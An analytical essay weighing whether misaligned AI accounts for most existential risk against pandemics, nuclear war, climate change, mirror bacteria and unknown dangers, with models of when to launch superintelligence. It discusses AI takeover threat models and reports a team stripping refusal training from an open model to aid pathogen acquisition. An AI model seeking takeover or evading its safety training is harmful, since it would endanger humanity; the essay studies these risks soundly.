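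Estimates of the existential risk from these dangers vary widely. Aird's database includes a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong, and estimates by James Fodor, who criticized Ord's book. All three cover roughly a century, but the survey and Fodor's estimates are for extinction only.

| Danger | Ord | Other estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
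| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 2% (conference), 0.0002% (Fodor) |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1% (conference), 0.005% (Pamlin and Armstrong) |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.01% (Pamlin and Armstrong) |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.05% (conference), 0.0001% (Pamlin and Armstrong) |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.01% | 0.00003% (Pamlin and Armstrong) |
| Asteroids and comets | 0.0001% | 0.00013% (Pamlin and Armstrong) |

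If we add up Ord's risk estimates, AI accounts for more than half of the total unless the risk from engineered pandemics is above about 4.3%, a third higher than his estimate. The risk from nuclear war would have to be 11 times his estimate to bring AI's share below half, and the risk from asteroids about 10,000 times.

### Nuclear war and climate change

A nuclear war could kill people far from any target by cooling the climate. Smoke from burning cities and oilfields would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites one team's estimate that famine could kill over 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Another team expects the fires to produce less soot and do less harm.

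Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive, and going from there to extinction is the least likely step. A team at RAND examined whether an AI trying to kill everyone could succeed using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. Vermeer (2025), in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, reports that launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would most likely leave survivors. People live in too many places to target, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. If an AI trying to cause extinction would probably fail, governments that are only trying to win a war are even less likely to cause it.

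Climate change could become catastrophic through heat, drought and crop failure, especially if warming sets off processes that cause more warming. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* puts the average temperature in 2024 at 1.55°C above the pre-industrial level, and warns that warming above 3°C would make some regions uninhabitable. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a model in which very high carbon dioxide levels break up low clouds and cause another 8°C of warming, though its developers consider this highly uncertain.

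Extinction, however, would require every region to become uninhabitable. Vermeer's team concluded that people could survive ordinary climate change by moving, to the poles if necessary. But they also found that a few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, would be enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the weight of plastic people make each year. Somebody would have to produce the gases on purpose and hide the factories from international monitors, so this possibility adds little to the risk from ordinary emissions.

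### What a long record of survival rules out

People have lived with asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases for at least 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this fact to put an upper limit on the total extinction risk from nature, including hazards nobody has discovered. If the yearly risk of extinction is *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, it would have had a one-in-ten chance. If we start from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the same one-in-ten standard gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

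Humanity's long survival could make extinction seem less likely than it was, because only survivors can look back at their history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias by assuming that humans needed some chance development, such as language, before anyone could study fossils. If extinction had been very likely, the few species that got that far would usually have done so quickly, so our long history suggests that it wasn't. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias less than doubles the limit. The argument fails only if the development takes a long and nearly fixed time, which they think is implausible.

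*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* makes a related argument about physics experiments. Cosmic rays cause collisions like those in particle accelerators far more often than physicists do, and none has destroyed the Earth. After allowing for the same bias, the paper puts the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

The record of human survival is less reassuring about collapse than about extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a warning by the researcher Seth Baum that this record doesn't reflect how natural hazards interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. A solar storm that could burn out today's power grids wouldn't have harmed people in the Stone Age.

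The record is nearly useless for estimating the risk from new technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the one-in-ten standard, surviving that long rules out only yearly extinction risks above 2.8%, and a yearly risk of 2.8% adds up to 94% over a century. There is no record for a virus that nobody can build yet, so any estimate has to come from thinking about how it might be made and what it would do.

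### Engineered pandemics

Disease rarely drives a species extinct by itself. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, it contributed to 3.7% of the known extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Engineered pathogens are a worry because people might combine features that rarely occur together in nature. In a "wildfire" scenario, the disease spreads so fast that food, water, power and policing break down. In a "stealth" scenario, it infects most of humanity before anyone has symptoms.

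Fodor thinks Ord's 1 in 30 is far too high, because extinction would require all of the following:

1. A pathogen that can kill practically everyone is biologically possible.
2. People learn how to make it.
3. Somebody who wants to use it manages to produce and spread it.
4. Quarantines and other public health measures fail everywhere.
5. Doctors and scientists don't find a treatment or vaccine in time.

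Fodor observes that the deadliest strain of Ebola kills about 90% of its victims, but a pathogen would have to kill over 99.9999% of humanity to leave only 7,000 people. Changing one feature of a virus also tends to change others. Ord's book describes an experiment in which the virologist Ron Fouchier passed bird flu between ferrets until it could spread through the air. The original strain killed an estimated 60% of the people it infected, but none of the six ferrets that caught the airborne version died.

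Fodor also doubts that anyone could test such a weapon on enough people, in enough climates, without the authorities noticing. A state might manage it, but would have little reason to, because the virus would be a poor deterrent. Nuclear weapons deter enemies because a country can prove it has them. To convince others that it had the virus, a country would have to reveal enough to help them prepare a defence.

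Some of these obstacles look weaker on inspection. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, but his team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main difficulty would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off. A stealth pathogen would partly solve that problem, because people wouldn't know to isolate themselves until they noticed the disease. As biotechnology gets cheaper, an attacker wouldn't have to be a state. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to turn anthrax into a weapon in the 1990s. Fodor replies that cheaper biotechnology also helps the far larger number of people who work on preventing disease.

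Fodor's objections are good reasons to expect a low number, but they don't justify a figure as specific as 0.0002%. Five steps of 7% each multiply to roughly that figure, and five steps of 50% each multiply to 3.1%, which is almost Ord's estimate. For most of these steps, nobody has evidence that could distinguish 7% from 50%. Fodor said nobody should take his estimates very seriously, and that he gave them to show how much he disagreed with Ord. He was also estimating only extinction, while Ord's figure includes collapses from which survivors never recover.

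Other estimates fall throughout this range. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the yearly existential risk from biological warfare and terrorism at 0.00019%, according to Aird, or about 0.02% a century. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) works out what the 2022 tournament's forecasts imply once people can engineer a pathogen that could cause extinction. If an engineered pandemic occurred, the implied chance of it ending humanity would be 0.2% for superforecasters and 3.9% for experts. The implied yearly extinction risks are 0.00016% for superforecasters and 0.023% for experts, or 0.016% and 2.3% a century.

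So the superforecasters roughly agree with Millett and Snyder-Beattie, and the experts are closer to Ord. Putting the lower figure in Ord's table raises AI's share of the total from 53% to 64%. With the experts' figure, AI also accounts for most of the total, because Ord's AI entry is 10%. But the experts' figure is higher than the 1.4% chance of a misalignment catastrophe that Garfinkel's premises imply, so anyone who accepted both would think engineered pandemics were the bigger danger.

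### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Evolution couldn't produce one from existing life, but scientists eventually might.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) urged scientists not to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Some of the 38 authors had hoped to make such bacteria themselves. Immune systems recognise most invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to mirror-image ones. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues wrote that they "cannot rule out" lethal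 infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

If they are right, mirror bacteria would overcome the main obstacle to extinction by disease, which is that isolated communities can avoid infected people. Those communities would still be exposed through soil, water and their own crops. The bacteria also wouldn't need a combination of features that is hard to engineer, since they could be deadly just by growing unchecked.

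Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, summarise the evidence since the warning. Mirror bacteria couldn't digest most natural sugars, but ordinary *E. coli* can live on substances that have no left or right form, such as glycerol. Soil, fresh water and animal tissue contain enough of these substances for some growth. To judge how dangerous an infection might be, Cooper and Sweere looked at people born with a single broken part of the immune system. Two such disorders kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably evade several parts of the immune system at once.

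Some antibiotics should still work against mirror bacteria, although they normally rely on the immune system to clear the remaining infection. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* casts doubt on whether they would work even that well. No drug could clear the bacteria from a forest or an ocean.

The main scientific reply is that mirror bacteria would starve. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports new modelling in which natural cells outcompete mirror bacteria in the wild. Cooper and Sweere accept that mirror bacteria would grow slowly, but argue that a slow-growing population still expands if almost nothing kills it. No one knows whether it would do so in a real pond or field. Participants at a 2025 workshop disagreed about the threat and said that much of the evidence needed to assess it was missing,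 according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

The warning hasn't had much independent confirmation either. Cooper co-wrote it, and Sweere works for the fund that grew out of it, which also requested the workshop. Making a mirror bacterium and seeing whether it spreads would settle the question, but nobody should do that. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments have to act before anyone creates the first one, which experts think could happen within a few decades.

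There is no good estimate of the existential risk from mirror bacteria, but it wouldn't have to be large to matter here. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they escape or somebody releases them this century, and that if this happens, there is a 5% chance it permanently ends humanity's prospects. That adds one percentage point to the total risk, which lowers AI's share in Ord's table to 50%. However, few people had thought about mirror life when Ord wrote his book, so his allowance for unforeseen risks may already cover it, in which case adding it would count it twice.

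### Dangers nobody has thought of

Ord put unforeseen human-made risks at 1 in 30, the same as engineered pandemics. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think that technologies which don't exist yet may pose the greatest direct risk of extinction. Both judgements may be impossible to check.

In 2024, members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that various events would kill over a million people in a single year during the next decade. They gave 23% for war, 22% for a natural pandemic and 21% for "the unexpected", meaning anything missing from their list. The last figure worried one of them, because the usual rules for updating probabilities don't work when the right possibility isn't on the list. Only four people gave a number, and a global catastrophe requires 800 times as many deaths as the threshold they used. The estimates are decent evidence that surprises are common, but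 very weak evidence about whether they could be permanent.

The doomsday argument estimates extinction risk from the number of people born so far, without listing individual dangers. It assumes you are a random pick from everyone who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If the final number were 100 trillion, you would be among the first 0.1%, which would be unlikely. On this reasoning, a smaller total and an earlier extinction are more probable. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, calculates an extinction risk of about 0.2% a year this century, or 18% over 100 years.

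That is close to Ord's 1 in 6, but I wouldn't call it confirmation.

The argument assumes that each of us is a random pick, which many philosophers reject. Somebody born when only a million people had ever lived could have reasoned the same way, and would have expected humanity to end long before now. The 18% also includes extinction by AI, so it doesn't measure how much risk comes from unknown dangers.

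Whether AI accounts for most of the risk in Ord's table therefore depends on the entry for unforeseen risks, which nobody knows how to estimate. If that entry were 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 30, AI would no longer account for most of the total.

### Would the survivors recover?

Most of the catastrophes described above would leave many people alive, so the existential risk they pose depends on what happens to the survivors. The Black Death killed up to half the people in parts of Europe, and epidemics killed around 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Fodor points out that civilisation continued in both places, which gives some grounds for optimism. But neither disaster was global, and civilisation in the Americas continued largely under the rule of the people who had brought the diseases.

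Survivors would also have plenty of time to rebuild. If the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year, they would have about a 99% chance of lasting another 10,000 years, roughly the time from the first farms to the present. They would start with domesticated crops, scrap metal and any surviving books. But the most accessible coal and oil would be gone, and the climate might be damaged.

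A second disaster could also strike before survivors had recovered from the first. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hit a world already under stress from huge volcanic eruptions. They think a nuclear war would probably not cause extinction directly, but would badly weaken humanity's ability to cope with anything else.

People who doubt a full recovery get much higher estimates. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, asked 31 researchers how much a full-scale nuclear war would damage humanity's long-term future, and got seven replies, including his own. Aird reports that combining these replies with the yearly chance of such a war gives an expected loss of about 0.29% of the future's value each year. Anders Sandberg's version of the model gives 0.051%. If those rates held for a century, the losses would be about 25%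 and 5%, compared with Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war.

Seven replies are weak evidence. An expected loss of value also includes futures that are somewhat worse but not ruined, so it isn't the same as a probability of existential catastrophe. Still, putting even the 5% into Ord's table would cut AI's share to 42%.

How much the majority claim depends on recovery varies with how likely misalignment is to cause a catastrophe. The LEAP experts' figures imply about a 5% chance of a global catastrophe from other causes by 2100, and the Metaculus forecasts about 26%. If advanced AI is certain to arrive, we can work out how many of those catastrophes could be permanent before misalignment lost its majority:

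| Chance of a misalignment catastrophe | With LEAP's 5% | With Metaculus's 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4% (Garfinkel's premises) | 28% of them | 5% of them |
| 8% (Carlsmith's original premises) | All of them | 33% of them |
| 33% (Shlegeris, if 95% of takeovers are existential) | All of them | All of them |

If a misalignment catastrophe is as likely as Shlegeris thinks, the chance of recovering from other catastrophes hardly affects the claim that misaligned AI accounts for most existential risk. With Carlsmith's original numbers, the claim fails only if other catastrophes are common and at least a third of them are permanent, which is hard to reconcile with how many people would survive most of them. With Garfinkel's numbers, it could fail even if 19 out of 20 collapses were temporary. These thresholds are too generous to the claim because they exclude permanent dictatorship and any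 other disaster that kills fewer than a tenth of humanity.

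## Whether aligned AI would reduce the other dangers

Many people who think misalignment accounts for most existential risk also expect aligned AI to nearly eliminate the other dangers. If they are right, engineered viruses and nuclear war threaten humanity mainly in the years before aligned AI arrives. Misalignment could then make up most of the risk even if it were fairly unlikely, because there would be little time for anything else to go wrong.

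### Risks that build up and risks taken once

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk lasts as long as humanity stays in some vulnerable condition, so it builds up over time. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could happen. A step risk comes from a change, such as building the first superintelligent AI. Humanity takes that risk once, and making the change more slowly doesn't generally increase the risk.

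Whether aligned AI would reduce other dangers affects which technology people should want first. Bostrom expected superintelligence to remove nearly all the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, and it might make other dangerous inventions safer too. If superintelligence came first, people might have to survive only the risk from AI, instead of facing the other inventions without its help and then AI as well.

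*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) combines Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human-made risks to get a risk of about 8% this century from developing dangerous technologies other than AI. Ord's estimate for AI is 10%. If the other technologies come first, the total risk is 8% plus a tenth of the remaining 92%, or about 17%. If AI comes first and makes the other technologies safe, the total is 10%.

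But rushing to develop AI first leaves less time for alignment research, as McAleese notes. If the rush raised the misalignment risk from 10% to more than 17%, humanity would be better off with the reverse order. He prefers what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. That could change the order without making AI arrive sooner.

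Some dangers are hard to classify. McAleese counts engineered pandemics as a step risk, but people don't forget how to make a virus once they have learned. Unless defences also improve, the danger continues every year, as it does with nuclear war.

Bostrom thought the risks of waiting were low compared with the one-time risk from AI. In *Superintelligence 27*, notes from a reading group on Bostrom's book, Kenzi Amodei gives a reason to doubt this. We can detect about 10²² stars, but no sign of a civilisation that has spread among them. Some stage between the birth of a star and the settling of space must therefore be extremely hard to get past. If that stage is still ahead of us, we will probably fail at it too. Misaligned AI of the kind Bostrom describes probably isn't the cause, because a machine that spread through space would be as visible as the civilisation it replaced. The danger would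 then have to be something else, probably something that strikes before advanced AI.

One reader replied that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet. The hard stage may also be behind us. If life almost never starts, the sky would look just as empty, and its emptiness would be no evidence about the future. The argument is a reason to take unknown dangers more seriously, but it can't support a particular probability for them.

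### How much the arrival date matters

Suppose that dangers other than AI carry a 9% risk per century, as in Ord's table, spread evenly over the years. Suppose also that when advanced AI arrives, there is a 10% chance that misalignment causes an existential catastrophe, and that if it doesn't, aligned AI ends all later risk.

If AI arrives in 50 years, humanity has a 4.6% chance of losing its future before then. It reaches the arrival in the other 95.4% of cases, and misalignment ends a tenth of those, which is 9.5% of the original total. Misalignment's share is 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 4.6), or 67%. In general, if *s* is the chance of surviving until AI arrives and *m* is the chance of a misalignment catastrophe when it does, the share is:

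*sm* ÷ (*sm* + 1 − *s*)

If AI arrives in 10 years, the other dangers have time to add less than one percentage point of risk, and misalignment accounts for 91% of the total. Its share falls to 50% if AI arrives in 100 years, even though the assumed difficulty of alignment is the same. The LEAP panel's median forecast for artificial general intelligence, 2050, gives 81%. Even with Garfinkel's 1.4% chance of a misalignment catastrophe, misalignment accounts for most of the risk if AI arrives within about 15 years.

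These high shares depend on the assumption that aligned AI ends all the other dangers. The table relaxes it, counting all the risk over the next 100 years:

| AI arrives in | Aligned AI ends other risks | Aligned AI halves them | Aligned AI has no effect on them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 91% | 68% | 55% |
| 50 years | 67% | 59% | 53% |
| 100 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Misalignment accounts for at least half of the risk in all of these cases, but only because the 10% risk assumed for misalignment is already more than the 9% for the other dangers. Aligned AI's effect on the other dangers matters more to somebody who puts the risk from misalignment at 5%. For that person, if AI arrives in 10 years, misalignment's share would be 84% if aligned AI ends the other dangers, 51% if it halves them, and 37% if it has no effect on them. If aligned AI doubled the other dangers, misalignment's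 share would be only 40% even for somebody who puts the risk from misalignment at 10%.

A partial reduction in the other risks is also less impressive over a longer period. Even when halved, they still add up at about 4.6% a century, while misalignment in this example is a one-time risk. If AI arrives in 10 years and halves the other risks, misalignment falls below half of the cumulative risk about 235 years from now. If AI ends the other risks, misalignment's share stays at 91%.

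Spreading the 9% evenly over the century isn't realistic either, because most of it comes from technologies that are immature or don't exist yet. The risk over the next ten years is therefore probably below 0.9%. If AI can make those technologies safe, this strengthens the case that misalignment accounts for most existential risk. However, AI that speeds up research might produce a century's worth of dangerous inventions in a decade or two. Humanity would still face the same inventions, only closer together, and would need AI to make each one safer.

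### What it costs to wait

If aligned AI would protect people from all other dangers, delaying it would leave them exposed to those dangers for longer. McAleese weighs this against the benefit of having more time for alignment research. He guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each extra year of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point, so alignment would take roughly 50 years to solve.

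McAleese uses Ord's estimates to work out the risk of waiting. Natural hazards, nuclear war and environmental damage add about 0.003% of risk a year, around 300 times less than he thinks a year of research removes. If those were the only other dangers, he thinks people could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without much risk building up (about 3% at that rate). The technological steps make waiting riskier. Spread over a century, their 8% risk comes to about 0.08% a year, still only a twelfth of what he thinks a year of research removes.

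The one percentage point is the weakest number in this comparison. McAleese's conclusion would just about hold if that number were ten times too high, but it would fail if researchers ran out of useful things to discover or if a dangerous technology were about to arrive. Delay could also make AI itself riskier, because as computer hardware gets cheaper, more groups can afford to build superintelligent AI, including some that can't afford a safety team.

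Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, uses the same tradeoff to derive a rule for when to launch AGI. Each year of delay raises the chance that AI will be safe, but exposes humanity to the other dangers for another year. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of safe AI has fallen to the yearly risk from those other dangers.

A 9% risk per century from the other dangers is about 0.09% a year. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining misalignment risk every year, Binder's rule is to wait until that risk falls to about 0.9%, which takes 23 years starting from 10%. If safety work removes only 2% of the remaining risk a year, waiting achieves less, and the rule allows launching at a risk of about 4.5%. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble. Selfish actors should accept even bigger risks,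 so sharing safety techniques with them might not always reduce existential risk, because a safer system could tempt someone who would otherwise have waited to launch it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) favors much less delay because he asks what is best for people already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that medicine developed by superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the threshold is 33%.

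In Bostrom's next model, people can wait for AI to become safer. Without superintelligence, everybody has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk annually, it is best under his formula to launch once the chance of disaster is below about 19%. Under Binder's rule, with the same rate of progress, it is best to wait until the chance is below 0.9%. Nearly all of this difference arises because Bostrom's model counts individual deaths as losses, while Binder's counts the loss of humanity's future. A person's yearly chance of dying in Bostrom's model is about 27 times humanity's yearly chance of losing its future in the example with a 9% risk per century.

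Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after people have built a very capable system, because they can then study the system itself. So he suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive development underground or into the military, and would leave people exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could reduce.

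None of this shows how to minimise existential risk, which Bostrom left for a later analysis. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he admitted that this analysis "might never get done". The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's case for speeding up AI abhorrent in the present circumstances. Another reader thought the paper's assumptions were so unusual that Bostrom should have made clear throughout how much depended on them. The 97% threshold gives no weight to people who haven't been born yet, so it is unsuitable for anyone who cares about future generations.

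### How AI might make people safer

Bostrom and McAleese think aligned AI could greatly reduce other existential risks, but it would need different methods for different dangers. Pandemics are the largest known danger in Ord's table after AI. A system that could spot a new virus early and design a treatment within days would make a natural outbreak much less dangerous. An engineered virus is a harder problem because the attacker can also use better technology.

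*Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes two ways to deal with the danger of engineered viruses. Biology might favour defence, so that good vaccines, filters and detectors beat any virus somebody could make, but nobody knows whether it does. Otherwise, AI would have to stop people from making or releasing such a virus, which might require more surveillance than the public would tolerate.

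AI could help prevent wars by advising governments on the consequences of their plans and helping them reach agreements. It might also check whether each side was keeping its promises, which would make agreements easier to sign. But Bernard thinks great power war may be even harder to prevent than natural disasters, and that introducing AI could speed up arms races.

McAleese suggests that aligned AI could help people settle other planets, so that civilisation would continue if the Earth were destroyed. Settlements would protect civilisation against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but much less against deliberate attacks. Somebody who wanted to kill everyone with a virus would try to send it to Mars too, and a hostile superintelligence that had conquered the Earth would be unlikely to spare a colony there. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning, but they will take many thousands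 of years to build.

In Ord's table, all natural hazards together pose about a 0.01% risk per century, so even perfect protection from asteroids, eruptions and ordinary diseases would remove only about a thousandth of the non-AI risk. To halve the non-AI risk, aligned AI would have to greatly reduce the risk from engineered viruses, other new technologies and dangers nobody has thought of. These are the areas where its help is hardest to predict.

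### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought many civilisations might pass through a dangerous period after they develop powerful technology. Some would learn to limit its use, and others would destroy themselves. The "time of perils" hypothesis is that humanity is in such a period now, and that existential risk will become very low if we survive it.

Bernard examines the version in which aligned AI brings the danger to an end, and in which reducing existential risk is therefore far more valuable than any other work. He lists 18 premises that it may need. The first five are Carlsmith's, running from the possibility of building power-seeking AI to humanity's permanent loss of power. The other 13 are:

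6. Risks other than misaligned AI are substantial, but they won't necessarily end humanity before aligned AI arrives.
7. Aligned AI will be capable enough to solve the other existential risks.
8. It will also eliminate the risk from misaligned AI.
9. It will stay aligned indefinitely.
10. Bad actors will never control AI that follows its operators' intentions.
11. There are no unknown dangers that will catch humanity unprepared.
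12. Aligned AI will produce a lot of value.
13. The lives of future people will be good.
14. The lives of animals won't be too bad.
15. Digital minds matter morally, and their lives won't be too bad.
16. Humanity won't meet aliens.
17. The value of the future is the sum of the value of everything good and bad in it.
18. Future lives don't count for much less just because they are in the future.

If the 18 premises were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true would be 0.0004%. At 75% each, it would be 0.6%. Bernard gives these figures only as an illustration, and he admits that some of the premises may be unnecessary. The figures may also be too low, for the same reasons as the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises.

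The claim that misalignment makes up most existential risk doesn't depend on whether animals have good lives or whether we should add up value across people, so it doesn't need premises 12 to 18, except for the possibility that aliens are dangerous. Premises 7 to 11 determine how far aligned AI would lower other risks.

Premise 8 is necessary because one company's success at alignment wouldn't stop another from building something misaligned. Bernard cites a report called *AGI and Lock-In*, which suggests that a dominant aligned AI could probably resist such challengers. But people might have to give up a lot of freedom to keep it dominant. Premise 9 is harder to test, because no experiment can show that a system's goals will stay the same for a thousand years while people keep modifying and replacing it. Premise 10 requires that no tyrant or terrorist ever gets hold of obedient AI, and it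 looks the least likely of the five.

If each of these five premises has a 75% chance of being true, and they are independent, there is a 24% chance that all of them are true. Suppose aligned AI arrives in 10 years, and that it ends the other risks if all five premises are true but has no effect on them otherwise. Misalignment's share of existential risk over the century is then 60% with a 10% misalignment risk, and 42% with a 5% risk. Both shares are probably too low. Bernard notes that the premises are correlated, since an AI that can deal with engineered viruses can probably deal with a misaligned rival too. AI could also still prevent many pandemics if one of the premises were false.

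### Thorstad's challenge

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that nobody has defended the expected fall in risk well enough, given how much depends on it. He starts with a world in which every century has the same value and the same risk, *r*. The expected value of the future is then (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* centuries, which is four centuries if the risk is 20% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds a tenth of a century, because something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards.

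A time of perils can greatly increase the value of the same cut, depending on how long the period lasts and how far the risk then falls. If the 20% risk lasts for two centuries, the cut is worth 160 centuries if the risk then falls to 0.01%, but only 1.6 centuries if it falls to 1%. If the dangerous period lasts for 50 centuries, the cut is again worth only about a tenth of a century, even if the risk then falls to 0.01%.

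Thorstad sees a tension in the case for the hypothesis. Its proponents think existential risk is high because humanity has invented such powerful technology. Future technology will be more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain why people will get better at handling technology faster than the technology gets more dangerous.

Thorstad considers three explanations, one of which is that humanity will become wiser. He accepts that institutions can improve but doubts that they can improve enough. For example, a country with 5% of the world's population would already suffer a twentieth of the harm from a global catastrophe, so acting in the interests of all humanity would make its reason to prevent one 20 times stronger. He thinks the hypothesis requires a far larger increase than that.

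The explanation Thorstad takes most seriously comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's model of economic growth. As people get richer, another purchase adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. They should therefore spend a growing part of their income on safety, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the largest risks come from technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a machine that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The model also assumes that the world spends the ideal amount on safety, but each country would rather let others pay.

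Thorstad rejects the third explanation, space settlement, because it would offer little protection from engineered viruses and misaligned AI in the next few centuries.

He acknowledges in a footnote that he doesn't discuss the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage every existential risk. This is a large omission, because that possibility is usually the main argument of people who think misalignment dominates. AI would also weaken some of his objections. It could do safety research on a scale no human institution could match, and might do it quickly enough to keep up with new dangers. But it wouldn't remove each country's incentive to leave the work of reducing risk to others.

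Thorstad also sets a higher standard than is needed for misalignment to account for most of the risk this century. For the future to be astronomically valuable, the risk has to become tiny and stay tiny for thousands of centuries. Misalignment can account for most of this century's risk if the other dangers just stay smaller than it for a few decades. Someone could agree with Thorstad that humanity will never be safe for long and still think AI is the main danger to people alive today.

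His challenge does apply to anyone who says aligned AI would bring other risks close to zero *permanently*. Bernard quotes a supporter who thinks the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI and many other sources. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how much one future technology will help against others, and there is very little evidence either way.

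### Choosing to use the help

An AI system might be able to reduce a danger, but people might not ask it to. Countries with nuclear weapons already know how to dismantle them, but keep them because they don't trust each other or because they want to be able to threaten people. Ord has complained that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophes, so a lack of ability isn't the only problem now.

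The operators of aligned AI may care more about gaining an advantage over their rivals than about everyone's safety. A government could ask its AI to design a treaty or to find a way to win a war by surprise. Good advice from the AI about the consequences would help only if the government listened.

Some protections need less agreement than others. One company could design a vaccine and publish the recipe, and people in most countries would benefit even if their governments did nothing to help develop it. Nuclear disarmament needs every nuclear power to take part, and a ban on making dangerous viruses needs nearly every country to enforce it. Aligned AI is therefore more likely to reduce the risk from disease than the risk from war, at least at first.

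Delays in using AI would also reduce misalignment's share of existential risk. In the example with a 10% misalignment risk and AI arriving in 10 years, suppose aligned AI could end every other danger immediately, but governments took another 30 years to allow it. The other dangers would continue at their old rate until then, and misalignment's share would be 74% instead of 91%.

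## What can still go wrong when AI is aligned

If an aligned AI system contributes to a catastrophe, the cause is either something people asked for or the combined effect of many separate requests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls the first misuse and the second systemic risk. Only permanent damage counts towards the existential risk that remains when AI is aligned, and making the damage permanent is usually the hardest part.

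### Cheap weapons

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent system to help design, make and release a virus that spreads like measles, is as deadly as Ebola and infects people before they have symptoms. A system aligned with the cultist would comply.

Large AI companies already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can undo that training. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose team retrained an openly available model for a few hundred dollars and made it far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Armies and some open-source developers will also want systems with fewer restrictions.

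A few people want to end the world. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make anthrax weapons, had recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s, including some trained scientists. Police found that it had enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen fears that AI will increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

But an attacker needs more than good advice. Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, believed there was a very simple way to make a bomb, and at least two people later came up with plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. A virus takes less material, but to cause extinction it would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off, which is the hardest step.

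Cyberweapons need hardly any materials, so AI could make them cheap sooner than other weapons. But people can repair computers and power stations, so a cyberattack would probably have to set off something worse, such as a nuclear war, to do permanent damage.

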